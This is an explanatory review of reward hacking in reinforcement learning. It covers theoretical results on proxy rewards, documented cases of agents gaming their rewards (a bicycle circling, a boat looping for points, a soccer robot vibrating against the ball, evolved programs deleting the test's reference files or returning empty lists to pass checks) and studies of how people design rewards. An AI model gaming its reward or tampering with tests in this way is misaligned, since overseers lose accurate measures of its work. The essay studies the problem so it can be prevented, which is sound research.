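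The result depends on these worsening trade-offs. If revenue and well-being always traded one for one, the agent could shift resources forever without changing the total. The result also assumes that the agent keeps pursuing gains too small to matter. Real training runs end, so we can't use the theorem, which describes unlimited optimisation, to predict how far a given system will go.

The theorem applies whenever the proxy includes fewer valued quantities (J) than there are in total (L). Under its conditions, a proxy with 999 of 1,000 valued quantities eventually does as badly as a proxy with one, and only a proxy with all 1,000 avoids this result. In this model, neither cutting terms nor adding some of the missing ones provides protection.

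Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long argued that human values are too complex for anyone to write a complete list of them. People care about friendship, novelty, freedom, fairness and much else, and no short principle implies all of it. A short goal therefore leaves out something that matters, and a powerful optimiser may sacrifice it. In Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), someone asks a machine that brings about specified outcomes to get their mother far away from a burning building. The building explodes and throws her body clear. Adding "alive" to the request would rule out that outcome but not, for instance, a severe brain injury.

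In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that losing even one value could ruin the future. Without boredom, for example, a civilisation might repeat its single best experience forever.

Yudkowsky's argument has not been proved as a theorem, though Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work supports the step from leaving something out of a goal to losing it, and the information bound that Marklund and colleagues proved expresses a similar idea in numbers. The step from complex values to the failure of short goals is more doubtful, because a short goal can refer to something complicated that is stored elsewhere. "Write what the user would approve of after careful thought" is a short instruction, and a language model trained on a vast amount of human writing has much of the information needed to apply it. The complexity is then in the model that judges the answers, which can make mistakes. The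 argument seems strong against formulas that add up a few measurements, and weaker against brief descriptions that a capable judge interprets.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies that don't require a complete list. One is to stop the agent from changing anything the proxy leaves out. Every gain in a suitable proxy is then a real gain, though it is hard to make an agent avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things. The other is to keep revising the proxy. People choose the quantities that currently bring the most benefit for the resources they use, let the agent work on those briefly, and then choose again. This works if the agent wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't interfere when they change its goal. If the agent might waste something, the best guarantee comes from switching it off immediately.

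When both remedies are used together, the reward function needs only two terms at a time. At each step, people reward the system for increasing the quantity that gives the most benefit for the resources it uses and reducing the one that gives the least, while everything else stays fixed. This process converges on the best possible state. A very short reward function can therefore work perfectly in theory, but only if people keep updating it and know what they want next.

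### The angle between two rewards

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) measure the difference between a proxy reward and the true reward as an angle. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They remove any part of each reward function that cannot affect how policies rank, then treat what remains as an arrow in the space of action frequencies. At 0°, the two rewards rank all policies identically, and at 180° they rank them in opposite orders. Below 90°, training on the proxy almost always improves the true reward at first.

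What happens next depends on the limits of what the agent can do. Suppose a robot has an hour to divide, and initially spends 20 minutes each on the attic, the kitchen and doing nothing. An hour in the attic is truly worth 1 and an hour in the kitchen 2, but the designers swapped the weights, so the proxy gives 2 for the attic and 1 for the kitchen. The angle between the true and proxy rewards is 60°, and both rewards start at 1.

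The quickest way to raise the proxy is to turn idle time into attic time, until the robot spends 40 minutes in the attic and 20 in the kitchen. This brings the proxy to 1.67 and the true reward to 1.33. With no idle time left, the robot can raise the proxy further only by taking time from the kitchen. It ends with 60 minutes in the attic and a proxy reward of 2, but the true reward has fallen back to its starting value of 1. Karwowski and colleagues show that the same thing happens in larger problems. Training moves the policy until it reaches a limit, then moves it along that limit in a direction that may lower the true reward. This can happen at each new limit, and a smaller angle makes it less likely.

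The same paper measured how often such drops occur in randomly generated environments, including mazes and branching trees, with random pairs of true and proxy rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The theorems give no such frequency, but this one can't serve as an estimate for real systems because the rewards were drawn at random rather than designed by people.

In this geometry, the number of terms matters only through its effect on the angle. In the three-room house, the proxy [1, 1, 0] is about 35° from the true reward [1, 1, 1]. Dropping the bedroom as well increases the angle to 55°. Adding the kitchen to the two-room proxy at half its correct weight reduces the angle to 16°, while adding it at four times its correct weight leaves the angle at 35°. A third term therefore helps here unless its weight is negative or at least four times the correct weight.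 This leaves more room for error than the arguments about bad weights might suggest, although a term for something nobody values would only increase the angle.

A smaller angle doesn't guarantee that a proxy is safe either. The proxy [1, 1, 1] is 25° from [1, 1.5, 3], but it is unsafe by the strict definition even when the robot makes fixed choices, while the proxy at 35° is safe.

The experiment's nearest measure of simplicity is sparsity, the share of reward values the researchers set to zero. Sparser rewards seem to have had slightly smaller drops, with a correlation of −0.09, compared with 0.29 between the drop and the angle. The direction of the sparsity correlation is a little uncertain because the paper describes the sparsity setting inconsistently. The researchers also made the true reward sparser along with the proxy, so they didn't test replacing a detailed true reward with a sparse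 proxy. Agents that gave more weight to the future had slightly larger drops (a correlation of 0.07), which fits the other half of the 2016 warning, about long timescales.

Karwowski and colleagues also derived a rule for stopping training before the true reward can fall. Designers estimate the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward, and stop training when the proxy's rate of improvement gets too low for that angle. In the one-hour example, the rule stops training once the rate falls below 87% of its initial value. The rate halves when the idle time runs out, so training would stop then, which is the best moment.

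The rule prevented the true reward from dropping in every experiment, but it often stopped too early, which lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment. The guarantee no longer holds if the designers underestimate the angle. Still, the rule reduces hacking without changing the reward function.

### Measured and unmeasured work

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model an agent that divides a fixed amount of effort among N qualities of its work, of which the designers measure only K. More effort on a quality always improves it, but by less and less. The agent behaves as if it gave each quality one of these weights:

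measured: λr + (1 − λ)w

unmeasured: (1 − λ)w

Here w is how much the designers value the quality, r is its weight in the reward, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the reward drives the agent's behaviour in place of the designers' real goal. The reward adds an incentive only for the qualities it measures, so the agent shifts effort towards them and away from the rest. The formula also applies when the weights are wrong. If a reward model overvalues length or flattery compared with other qualities, the agent puts too much effort into those.

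In one example, two qualities are equally valuable but only one is measured, with λ at one half and r equal to w. Each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it. The agent puts 80% of its effort into the measured quality, and the total value is 5.1% below the best possible. Wang and Huang call this an equilibrium because the agent is responding correctly to its incentives, so there is no bug to fix.

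They also argue that tools make the problem worse. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, namely whether the agent uses it correctly, and some pairs of tools add another, such as whether one tool's output is suitable input for the other. If every pair adds one, 10 tools add at least 55 qualities and 100 tools at least 5,050. Evaluators who check five qualities per tool could cover 91% of the 55 but only about 10% of the 5,050. Coverage falls towards zero if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

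Wang and Huang conclude from this that hacking gets worse without limit, but that doesn't follow from their model. The table extends the example to many equally valuable qualities. Its last column shows an agent driven entirely by the reward, a case that Wang and Huang exclude.

| Share of qualities measured | Value lost when λ is one half | Value lost when only the reward matters |
|---|---|---|
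| 90% | 1.2% | 5.1% |
| 50% | 5.1% | 29% |
| 33% | 5.7% | 42% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 68% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 90% |

The harm from low coverage depends heavily on λ. When λ is one half and the designers measure almost nothing, the reward favours so few qualities that most of the effort still goes where the designers want it, but the same coverage is disastrous when only the reward matters. The paper has no experiments that would indicate the value of λ.

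One response is to have a single judge score the whole result instead of checking thousands of qualities separately. In Wang and Huang's model, the designers' true objective is itself a single number, the weighted sum of all N qualities, so a judge who reported that sum accurately would leave nothing unmeasured. Their reply that a single score measures only one thing therefore seems mistaken. Real judges miss things, but coverage depends on how many qualities affect the score rather than on the number of scores.

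The underlying idea comes from economics. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain why employers so often pay fixed wages, even when they can measure output well and workers respond strongly to incentives. They argue that most jobs include several tasks, and a bonus for one draws attention away from the others. A school that pays teachers according to test scores may get higher scores but less curiosity and creative thinking. If the unmeasured tasks matter enough, and teachers do a reasonable job without a bonus, the best bonus may be small or zero, even though the school can measure test scores accurately.

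This is a real argument for rewarding fewer things, but it depends on what the agent does without the reward. Teachers on a salary still teach, while a robot that starts with random movements does nothing useful until it gets a reward. A language model is closer to the teacher, because it has learned a lot from human writing before reinforcement learning begins. Weaker incentives for it could mean stopping training early or penalising the policy for moving far from its starting point.

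Neither of these shortens the reward function, and shortening it can do the opposite of what Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend. For example, if a school pays for reading and mathematics scores, then stops paying for reading but keeps the mathematics bonus just as large, its scheme is simpler, but reading is now neglected along with the other unrewarded subjects.

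## Cases from games, simulated robots and evolved programs

The cases people usually cite against complicated rewards involve a simulated bicycle, a soccer robot, a racing boat and a robot arm. In all four, the agent earned reward for something on the way to the goal and could keep collecting it without reaching the goal. But in many other cases, an agent or a program produced by simulated evolution hacked a score that could be written in one line.

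### Rewards for progress

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then to ride it to a goal. Randløv (1998) explains in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, an article for a Danish physics magazine, that the only reward signal for balancing was a penalty when the bicycle fell over. After about 500 falls on average, the agent could stay upright for 1,000 seconds.

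That penalty doesn't encourage riding in any particular direction, so for the second task the agent also got a reward for moving towards the goal. According to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), the agent then rode in small circles and never reached the goal. In each circle, it earned reward while moving closer to the goal and lost none while moving away.

Suppose the goal is 1,000 metres away, each metre of progress earns 1 point, and the circle is 40 metres across. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 points. Each lap earns 40, so the circling bicycle is ahead after 26 laps and can keep going. Subtracting 1 point for each metre the bicycle moves away from the goal would fix this, because a lap would then earn nothing. Removing the progress reward would also fix it, but the agent would have had little to learn from, because a bicycle that has only just learned to stay upright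 is unlikely to reach a distant goal by accident.

The soccer robot's designers rewarded it for touching the ball, presumably because a team needs the ball to score, and it learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a long overview of the field, describes the robot as repeatedly touching and "untouching" the ball instead of trying to win. Again, the robot gained reward with each touch and lost none by breaking contact.

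OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and OpenAI used those points as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored 20% higher than human players on average.

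*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a review of such cases, treats the points for targets as badly designed shaping. The points had that effect, but OpenAI did not add them to speed up learning. Its researchers used the game's existing score and assumed it would reflect finishing the race. A simpler reward, given only for finishing, would have closed this loophole. OpenAI instead suggested imitating human players, having people rate some of the agent's attempts, or inferring a common-sense reward from many similar games. It warned that an inferred reward could also have errors.

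The robot arm is the case with the most complicated reward. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated arm to stack one Lego brick on another. Their full reward had five parts. Three were fixed amounts given for reaching the first brick, lifting it and stacking it. The other two increased smoothly, one as the gripper approached the first brick and the other as the held brick approached the second.

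While the researchers were designing this reward, the arm learned to flip the brick over instead of lifting it. Krakovna and colleagues explain that the grasping reward measured the height of the brick's bottom face, which is off the table when the brick is upside down. This wrong reference point in one part of the reward was enough to spoil the result, as the argument that more parts mean more flaws would predict. But the fix that Krakovna and colleagues describe makes the reward longer, because it would also require the top face to be above the bottom face and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick.

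In another failure, the arm kept hold of the brick because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. Under the final reward function, a finished stack earns 1 at every time step and a held brick earns at most 0.5, so stacking earns more in total. If the earlier values were similar, the reward already favoured stacking, and the arm failed to learn it because it never got past the temporary loss of reward.

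Rewarding only a finished stack would have removed both problems. But the arm learned nothing from that reward alone when it started with both bricks on the table. It succeeded once Popov and colleagues started each attempt at a random point along a run by an already trained controller, so that the finished stack was sometimes only a few movements away. This supports using simple rewards, since designers can sometimes make one workable by changing where the agent starts. However, this requires a person or program that can already do at least part of the task.

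### Bonuses that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses designers can safely add. The designers choose a function Φ, called a potential, which gives every state a number, such as a higher number for states closer to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives a bonus of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

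on top of its ordinary reward. Here γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that shrinks a reward for each step the agent has to wait for it. This method is called potential-based shaping.

For example, let point A be 10 metres from the goal and point B 9 metres from it. Let Φ be minus the distance to the goal, so Φ(A) = −10 and Φ(B) = −9, and let γ = 1. The table compares the potential-based bonus with a plain one that gives 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts nothing for moving away.

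| Movement | Potential-based bonus | Plain bonus |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | −9 − (−10) = +1 | +1 |
| B to A | −10 − (−9) = −1 | 0 |
| One lap, A to B to A | 0 | +1 |
| 100 laps | 0 | +100 |

The potential-based bonus cancels in this way on any route that returns to its starting point. On other routes, the potentials of the states in between cancel, leaving only Φ at the end minus Φ at the start. If the designers set Φ to zero in every state that ends an episode, every completed episode that starts at A earns a total bonus of 10, whatever the agent does on the way. Adding 10 to every score can't change which policy is best.

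The argument still works when γ is below 1, though the bonuses over a lap no longer sum to exactly zero. With γ = 0.99, going from A to B and back earns 0.199 points. But it also delays the rest of the trip by two steps, which reduces the value of the remaining bonus from 10 to 9.801, so the total is still 10.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy score higher than a better one in some environment, so designers who use one need to know something about their environment to rule this out. They traced several well-known shaping failures to bonuses of these other kinds. Wiewiora later proved, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, that for several common learning methods, potential-based shaping has the same effect as giving the agent different initial estimates of how good its actions are, which experience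 can then correct.

For the soccer robot, the designers could set Φ to 1 when the robot is touching the ball and 0 when it isn't. With γ = 1, the robot would gain a point when it reached the ball and lose that point when it broke contact, so vibrating would earn nothing. A less strict fix is to reward only the first touch. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that one-time bonuses prevent repeated collection but can still change which course of action the agent prefers. For instance, the robot might run to the ball when it should be defending the goal.

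A sum of potential-based bonuses is also potential-based, so designers could add 20 of them to a reward without changing the best policy. Yet one bonus that wasn't potential-based was enough to make the bicycle go in circles. The form of an added term therefore matters more than its presence, which weakens the claim about complicated rewards if complexity is measured by counting terms, because the count doesn't show what form they take.

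In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) tested both forms on small grid mazes where an agent had to find the one gap in a wall or a line of lava. None of the 20 agents given a plain bonus for moving closer learned the task. By their calculation, stepping back and forth between two neighbouring squares would earn about as much over time as reaching the goal. With a potential based on the shortest walking distance, agents learned to cross the lava faster than they did with no bonus.

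The same experiments show two limits of potential-based shaping. It guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but training may not find that policy. Some agents that could see only a small area got stuck in loops and never learned, even with the walking-distance potential. The guarantee also doesn't make training safe. A potential based on straight-line distance caused more than twice as many deaths in the lava early in training. The potential was negative everywhere except in the states that end an episode, where it has to be zero, so dying brought an immediate bonus. Halfway to the goal, a step into the lava earned about 0.5 and the best step towards the goal about 0.12. Over a whole episode the bonuses even out and an agent that dies misses the reward for arriving, but early in training the agent hasn't learned this yet.

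*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that, on a simulated humanoid, potential-based terms hardly sped up learning but were much less sensitive to scaling than ordinary shaping terms. This is relevant to the argument about badly chosen weights, because a mistake in a term's weight should do less damage if the term can't change the best policy.

### Scores with one term

Potential-based shaping also preserves any hack that the original reward already favours. The original reward can be very short and still have this problem, as many cases from simulated evolution illustrate. In this method, software generates many candidate programs or creatures, scores them, and breeds the next generation from those with the highest scores. It isn't reinforcement learning, but it searches for high scores in much the same way. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital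 Evolution*, collected first-hand accounts of the results, including these:

| What the researchers wanted | What they scored | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Creatures that walk or crawl | Average speed along the ground over ten seconds | Tall, rigid bodies that fell over |
| Creatures that jump | Greatest height of the centre of gravity | Tall towers that stood still |
| Creatures that jump | Greatest height of the block that started lowest | Long poles that flipped upside down |
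| A working sorting program | Whether the output was in order | A program that always returned an empty list |
| A program with the correct output | How closely the output matched a stored file | A program that deleted the stored files |

The last two cases come from GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software. After one program deleted the files, the test had nothing left to compare, so it gave every program in that generation a perfect score. In another project, the researchers limited each program's processor time, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because sleeping uses none.

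None of these scores uses weights, a bonus for partial progress or a neural network. Most fail because they leave out part of what the task requires. A correctly sorted list is in order and contains the same items as the original, but the researchers checked only the order. Checking the items too would have ruled out the empty list, but it would have made the rule longer.

Most of the repairs also added something to the evaluation. The researcher Karl Sims let the falling creatures settle before scoring began. Lehman and colleagues report that GenProg eventually produced working programs after the researchers changed the score or prohibited certain behaviours. The designer of the jumping creatures, however, replaced one simple measurement with another, and some creatures exploited the new one by somersaulting, which improved their scores nearly tenfold.

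A score can also be simple to state but complicated to compute. In one case, a team searched for arrangements of carbon atoms with the lowest energy, using a model that physicists had carefully checked. The search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected the model, but gave up on the collaboration when the next results broke a different physical law. The problem was in the model that computed the energy, since "lowest energy" is about as simple as an objective can be.

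### Counting the examples

Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 cases by 2020, and a later version of their list, with cases up to 2021, has 62. Only three of the 62 describe a reward with more than one part. The first is the bicycle. The second is a robot vacuum cleaner whose owner rewarded it for speed and penalised it for hitting its bumpers. It learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers at the back. The third is a text generator that started writing obscenities after a coding error reversed the signs of both its reward and a penalty.

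In at least ten entries, the reward is a single measurement, such as forward speed or time spent off the ground. Seven involve a learned reward, and about 20 depend on a bug or glitch in a simulator, game or other program. Some entries belong to more than one of these groups, and many of the rest involve game scores. It appears that most of the hacked rewards were simple and that long lists of terms rarely caused the hacking.

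However, most entries are only a sentence or two long, and they tend to mention just the part of the reward that failed. The entry for the Lego-stacking arm, for example, mentions one measurement of height, although Popov and colleagues' reward had as many as five parts. Someone who counted terms from the list would classify that reward as simple. The boat's reward is hard to classify because the researchers treated it as a single number, while the agent received it as many small, scattered rewards.

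The larger problem is that nobody counted the rewards that agents didn't hack. Suppose designers wrote 1,000 rewards with one term, of which agents hacked 30, and 100 rewards with many terms, of which agents hacked 20. A complete list of the hacks would contain more simple rewards than complicated ones, even though agents hacked 3% of the simple rewards and 20% of the complicated ones. With different totals, the same list could appear even if agents hacked simple rewards at a higher rate.

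The lists are also incomplete. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 stories as "greatest hits" from 90 submissions, and they explain that researchers had published few such results because they saw them as distractions. Cases also have to be easy to explain if people are going to pass them on, and a creature that falls over instead of walking is probably easier to explain than a robot that neglects one of its 20 reward terms. This would make simple rewards look worse than they are. The collections also overlap, since at least 17 of the 62 entries appear in Lehman and colleagues' paper, so they aren't independent evidence.

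The list also leaves out successes. OpenAI remarks that imperfect proxies often work well. The five-part reward for the robot arm was complicated and eventually produced an arm that could stack bricks, but the list includes it only for an earlier failure.

A case report can establish that a particular kind of hack occurs. It is especially convincing when the researchers changed one thing and the behaviour stopped, as with the creatures that fell over until Sims let them settle first. By that standard, there is good evidence that agents will exploit a repeatable bonus for progress, and equally good evidence that a search will exploit a single measurement. To compare how often these happen, researchers would have to choose a set of rewards before knowing which had failed, and then check them all. Knox and colleagues' review of 19 driving papers came closer to this than the collections do, but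 they looked for flaws in the reward functions and didn't test whether trained cars exploited them.

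## How experts write reward functions

Collections of reward hacking examples leave out the reward functions that nobody hacked. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* by giving 30 people the same task and checking every reward function they submitted. Nearly all the participants made the reward function more complicated than necessary, and just over half submitted one that could favour the wrong behaviour.

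### Four numbers to choose

The task takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. At each of 200 steps, the agent can move one square, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate in the previous step, and it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again, and it then has to go back to the water to drink. The aim is to be hungry for as few steps as possible.

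A reward function for this task is a list of four numbers. In order, they are the rewards for being hungry and thirsty, hungry but not thirsty, thirsty but not hungry, and neither. The true reward is [0, 0, 1, 1], which gives 1 point for every step without hunger and ignores thirst. The agent still has to learn to drink, because thirst stops it from eating.

The participants came from four US research universities. Seventeen were PhD students, seven advanced undergraduates, five master's students and one a postdoctoral researcher. All had researched or used reinforcement learning, or had passed a class that covered it in depth, so "expert" here mostly means a well-trained student. In a one-hour session, each chose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings, trained at least three agents, and explained their decisions aloud. Participants who trained the ten best agents would receive a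 $10 bonus.

Every available algorithm could learn from the sparse reward [0, 0, 1, 1] without shaping, but 97% of the participants added shaping anyway. They may have been following habits from harder tasks, where sparse rewards often fail. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, Booth and colleagues found that 15 had shaped their most recent reward, 22 had refined it by trial and error, and 7 had seen an agent exploit a loophole in it.

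The researchers checked each submitted reward by calculating its best policy and comparing that with the best policy for the true reward. This ruled out unlucky training as a cause of failure, but the calculation used each participant's own discount factor, which may have caused some of the failures. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed. With them in opposite corners, only 14 passed, so 53% of the participants had failed to encode the task. The first 12 participants worked on a six-by-six grid, and eight of them failed. The researchers switched to a four-by-four grid because people were struggling, but eight of the other 18 failed too.

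### A reward for drinking forever

One participant set the reward at 1.0 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1.0 for being both, 0.3 for being only hungry, and −0.35 for being only thirsty, reasoning that it is better to be free of thirst than free of hunger. The policy that earns the most under this reward is to stay at the water and keep drinking without ever eating, even though the participant's ranking sounds sensible.

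Rough arithmetic shows why. In the hardest layout of the four-by-four grid, the food and water are nine steps apart. The table shows a lucky round trip, in which the agent reaches the food before it gets thirsty. It can then eat for about ten steps on average before it gets thirsty again.

| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food, hungry but not thirsty | 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
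| Eat, neither hungry nor thirsty | 9 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| Eat once more as thirst returns | 1 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −1.0 | −9.0 |
| Drink | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Whole trip | 29 | 0.09 on average | 2.65 |
| Staying at the water instead | 29 | 0.3 | 8.7 |

Most trips would go worse than this, because the agent has a 0.9⁹, or about 39%, chance of walking nine steps without getting thirsty, and otherwise it has to turn back without eating. If it drinks for all 200 steps, it earns a proxy reward of about 60 and a true reward of zero.

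The participant's reward fails because of the sizes of the four numbers, not their order, and because of how many steps the agent spends in each situation. The reward [−0.02, 0, −0.01, 1] ranks the four situations in the same order, but under it a lucky trip earns about 8.8 and drinking earns nothing.

The same arithmetic explains why the layout matters. Another participant's reward, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], passed with food and water in adjacent corners but failed with them in opposite corners. A lucky trip earns about 0.67 per step when the food is three steps away but only 0.48 when it is nine steps away, while drinking always earns 0.5. A designer who trained an agent in the adjacent-corner layout might not have noticed the problem.

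Both rewards have the same flaw as the soccer robot's, and potential-based shaping would have prevented it.

### Ranking situations instead of adding up rewards

About 83% of the participants ranked how good each situation was and chose reward values to match the ranking. One gave −1 to the worst situation, 1 to the best and −0.25 to another, then decided to "just assign some arbitrary small value" to the last. But training raises the total reward over many steps, so a small reward available at every step can be worth more than a large one that takes many steps to reach.

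Only 30% of the participants mentioned how rewards accumulate. One of them explained that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty could keep the agent at the water, yet the same person wrote the [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0] reward. Booth and colleagues concluded that neglecting accumulation was the main cause of the invalid rewards. They based this on what participants said while working, which seems like good evidence of how the participants were thinking. Still, ranking situations didn't always lead to failure. Even if all 16 people who failed had ranked them, about nine others did so and passed.

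At least 13 of the 29 people who added shaping submitted a reward that passed in both layouts, so unneeded shaping was risky but often harmless. We can't tell from the study how much riskier shaping was than leaving the reward alone, because only one participant left it alone and the test defined success as matching [0, 0, 1, 1], which the plain reward does automatically.

The study also can't show whether rewards with more terms are worse, because every reward, including the true one, had four numbers. The true reward is simpler in that it doesn't depend on thirst, which matters only because it interferes with eating.

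### Rewards that suit one algorithm

Each participant tried about four different rewards. Booth and colleagues were concerned that trial and error leads to overfitting, where a reward works well with the algorithm the designer tested it on but badly with others. They trained new agents on every reward the participants had tried, using standard versions of three algorithms.

The researchers examined 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easier layout. For 15 of them (68%), a reward they had tried but not submitted did clearly better with at least one of the three algorithms. One person's earlier reward kept an agent fed for about 28 steps per episode with the DDQN algorithm, compared with about 0.2 steps for the submitted reward. People fairly easily count as overfitting on this measure, because the submitted reward has to lose with only one algorithm.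 When the researchers averaged the results across the algorithms instead, 11 of 24 people had overfitted.

They also ran a much larger search without participants, testing 5,196 rewards with a standard method called Q-learning. A reward's rank under one discount factor was almost uncorrelated with its rank under another, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12. Among 107 rewards that participants had written, the true reward [0, 0, 1, 1] worked best for two of the four algorithms, PPO and A2C, but not for DDQN or Q-learning. Shaping can therefore sometimes help an agent learn even when it isn't necessary.

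In the larger search, the best reward at the usual discount factor was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], which also ignores thirst. Since every episode has the same length, this is the true reward on a different scale and has the same best policy. In 1,000 further runs, it did at least as well at two other discount factors as the rewards that had originally ranked first there. It fell behind when the researchers raised the learning rate, which controls how much each experience changes the agent's estimates. Ignoring thirst was therefore often good for learning as well as for correctness, but no single reward was best in every setting.

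### Published driving rewards

Booth and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one task, and that designers usually don't have a known true reward to compare with. By contrast, Knox and colleagues reviewed rewards that researchers had published for a realistic task, driving, but nobody knows the exact true reward for it.

Eight of the ten rewards the reviewers studied most closely had between three and five terms. Another multiplied a racing car's speed by a factor for its heading and position, and the last had three terms that applied during a trip plus separate amounts for the different ways the trip could end. These rewards are short compared with the humanoid rewards of more than 20 terms, so even a short reward can be badly wrong.

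Knox and colleagues developed eight sanity checks. Four test for definite faults: unsafe shaping, a ranking of trips that people would reject, too much tolerance for risk, and loopholes that trained agents exploit. The other four give warnings about missing outcomes, double counting, tuning by trial and error, and incomplete descriptions in the published paper. The driving rewards did badly on the checks for shaping, ranking and risk.

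Seven of the nine reward functions tested gave a crash a higher score than staying parked, including the one published with CARLA, a driving simulator. The CARLA reward has five terms, one of which gives 1 point for every metre of progress. Suppose a car drives 500 metres, reaches 60 km/h, swerves into the other lane and crashes. It earns 500 points for progress and 3 for speed, then loses 2 for leaving its lane and 0.00002 for the damage. The total is about 501, while a parked car gets 0.

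Raising the penalty for total damage to 1,000 would lower the crashing car's score to −499 without changing the number of terms. The reward would then pass this check, but it would still favour driving over staying parked even if the car crashed about once per kilometre. The penalty would have to be far larger to require safe driving.

The two rewards that did rank parking above crashing had only three terms each, which is some evidence for keeping rewards short. However, they were also the only two of the nine without shaping, so the review doesn't isolate the effect of having fewer terms. One of them, for crossing an intersection, gives −0.01 at each step, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the other side. It gives nothing for speed or partial progress, so the car can't build up a high score before it crashes. Even so, a car maximizing these rewards would accept a crash about every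 kilometre under one and every 110 metres under the other.

Passing some of the checks can require a longer reward. If a reward omits passenger comfort, for example, it doesn't discourage harsh braking, and fixing this takes another term. Flawed rewards don't always lead to visible hacking. Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the published driving results, perhaps because the designers had noticed such behaviour during trial and error and changed the reward.

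### Help for designers

The argument that short rewards are safer because people can check them depends on practitioners being able to judge a list of four numbers. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, tested this with 11 practitioners and the same food-and-water task. The participants looked at pairs of rewards and tried to pick the one that would train the better agent. When they saw only the numbers, they were right 65% of the time, and six of them did no better than chance. The study was small and didn't compare short rewards with longer ones, but it suggests that a short reward can still be hard to judge.

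The participants did much better, choosing correctly 93% to 95% of the time, when they also had a score for how well each reward agreed with an expert's ranking of 12 example runs. The score is 1 if the reward ranks the runs exactly as the expert does and −1 if it reverses the order. In this study, the "expert" ranking came from the true reward, so the score was a strong hint. In a real project, a person would have to rank the runs and might do it badly. But nobody has to understand a reward's formula to use the score, so it could work just as well for a long formula.

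In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) propose a more systematic way to write the reward. Designers start from the outcomes they care about, find ways to measure them, and drop measurements that others already account for. They then set the weights by asking people to choose between hypothetical results, such as a faster trip and a cheaper one. This method tends to shorten the reward, but Shi and Knox recommend adding measurements when an agent could game the existing ones. They hope an agent can then score well on all of them only by doing roughly what the designers want.

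Language models can now do much of the work of writing reward functions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a model writes a reward, trains a policy on it, and revises the reward based on the results. These rewards typically perform far better than human-written ones, but many of the systems measure success with a benchmark score that people designed, which can also be flawed. On walking and crawling tasks for a simulated humanoid, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and human raters found all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote simple scripts that made the humanoid hop while facing backwards or rock in place, and these scripts scored about as well.

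## Experiments that compare simple and complicated rewards

The food-and-water study couldn't show whether extra terms cause hacking. To find out, researchers would have to make a reward more complicated while changing nothing else. Shihab and colleagues came closest to this in an experiment separate from their count of expert-labelled episodes. They found somewhat more hacking under complex rewards, but they didn't define "complex", and two other properties of the reward had larger effects.

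### Varying three properties at once

The experiment varied the reward's density, complexity and alignment (how well it matched the true objective). Each property had two levels, giving eight kinds of reward. The researchers tested each kind in five environments they had built, with 15 random seeds (different random starting conditions) in each, for a total of 600 runs. Half the runs used complex rewards and half used simple ones, with the same mix of density and alignment in both halves.

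| Change to the reward | Change in hacking frequency | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse to dense | −0.187 | below 0.001 |
| Poorly aligned to well aligned | −0.312 | below 0.001 |
| Simple to complex | +0.094 | 0.003 |
| Extra effect of dense and well aligned together | −0.076 | 0.021 |
| Extra effect of dense and complex together | +0.052 | 0.089 |
| Extra effect of well aligned and complex together | −0.089 | 0.012 |

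The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the property had no effect. A change of 0.094 presumably means 9.4 percentage points, such as a rise from 30% to 39.4%, though the paper doesn't give the underlying rates.

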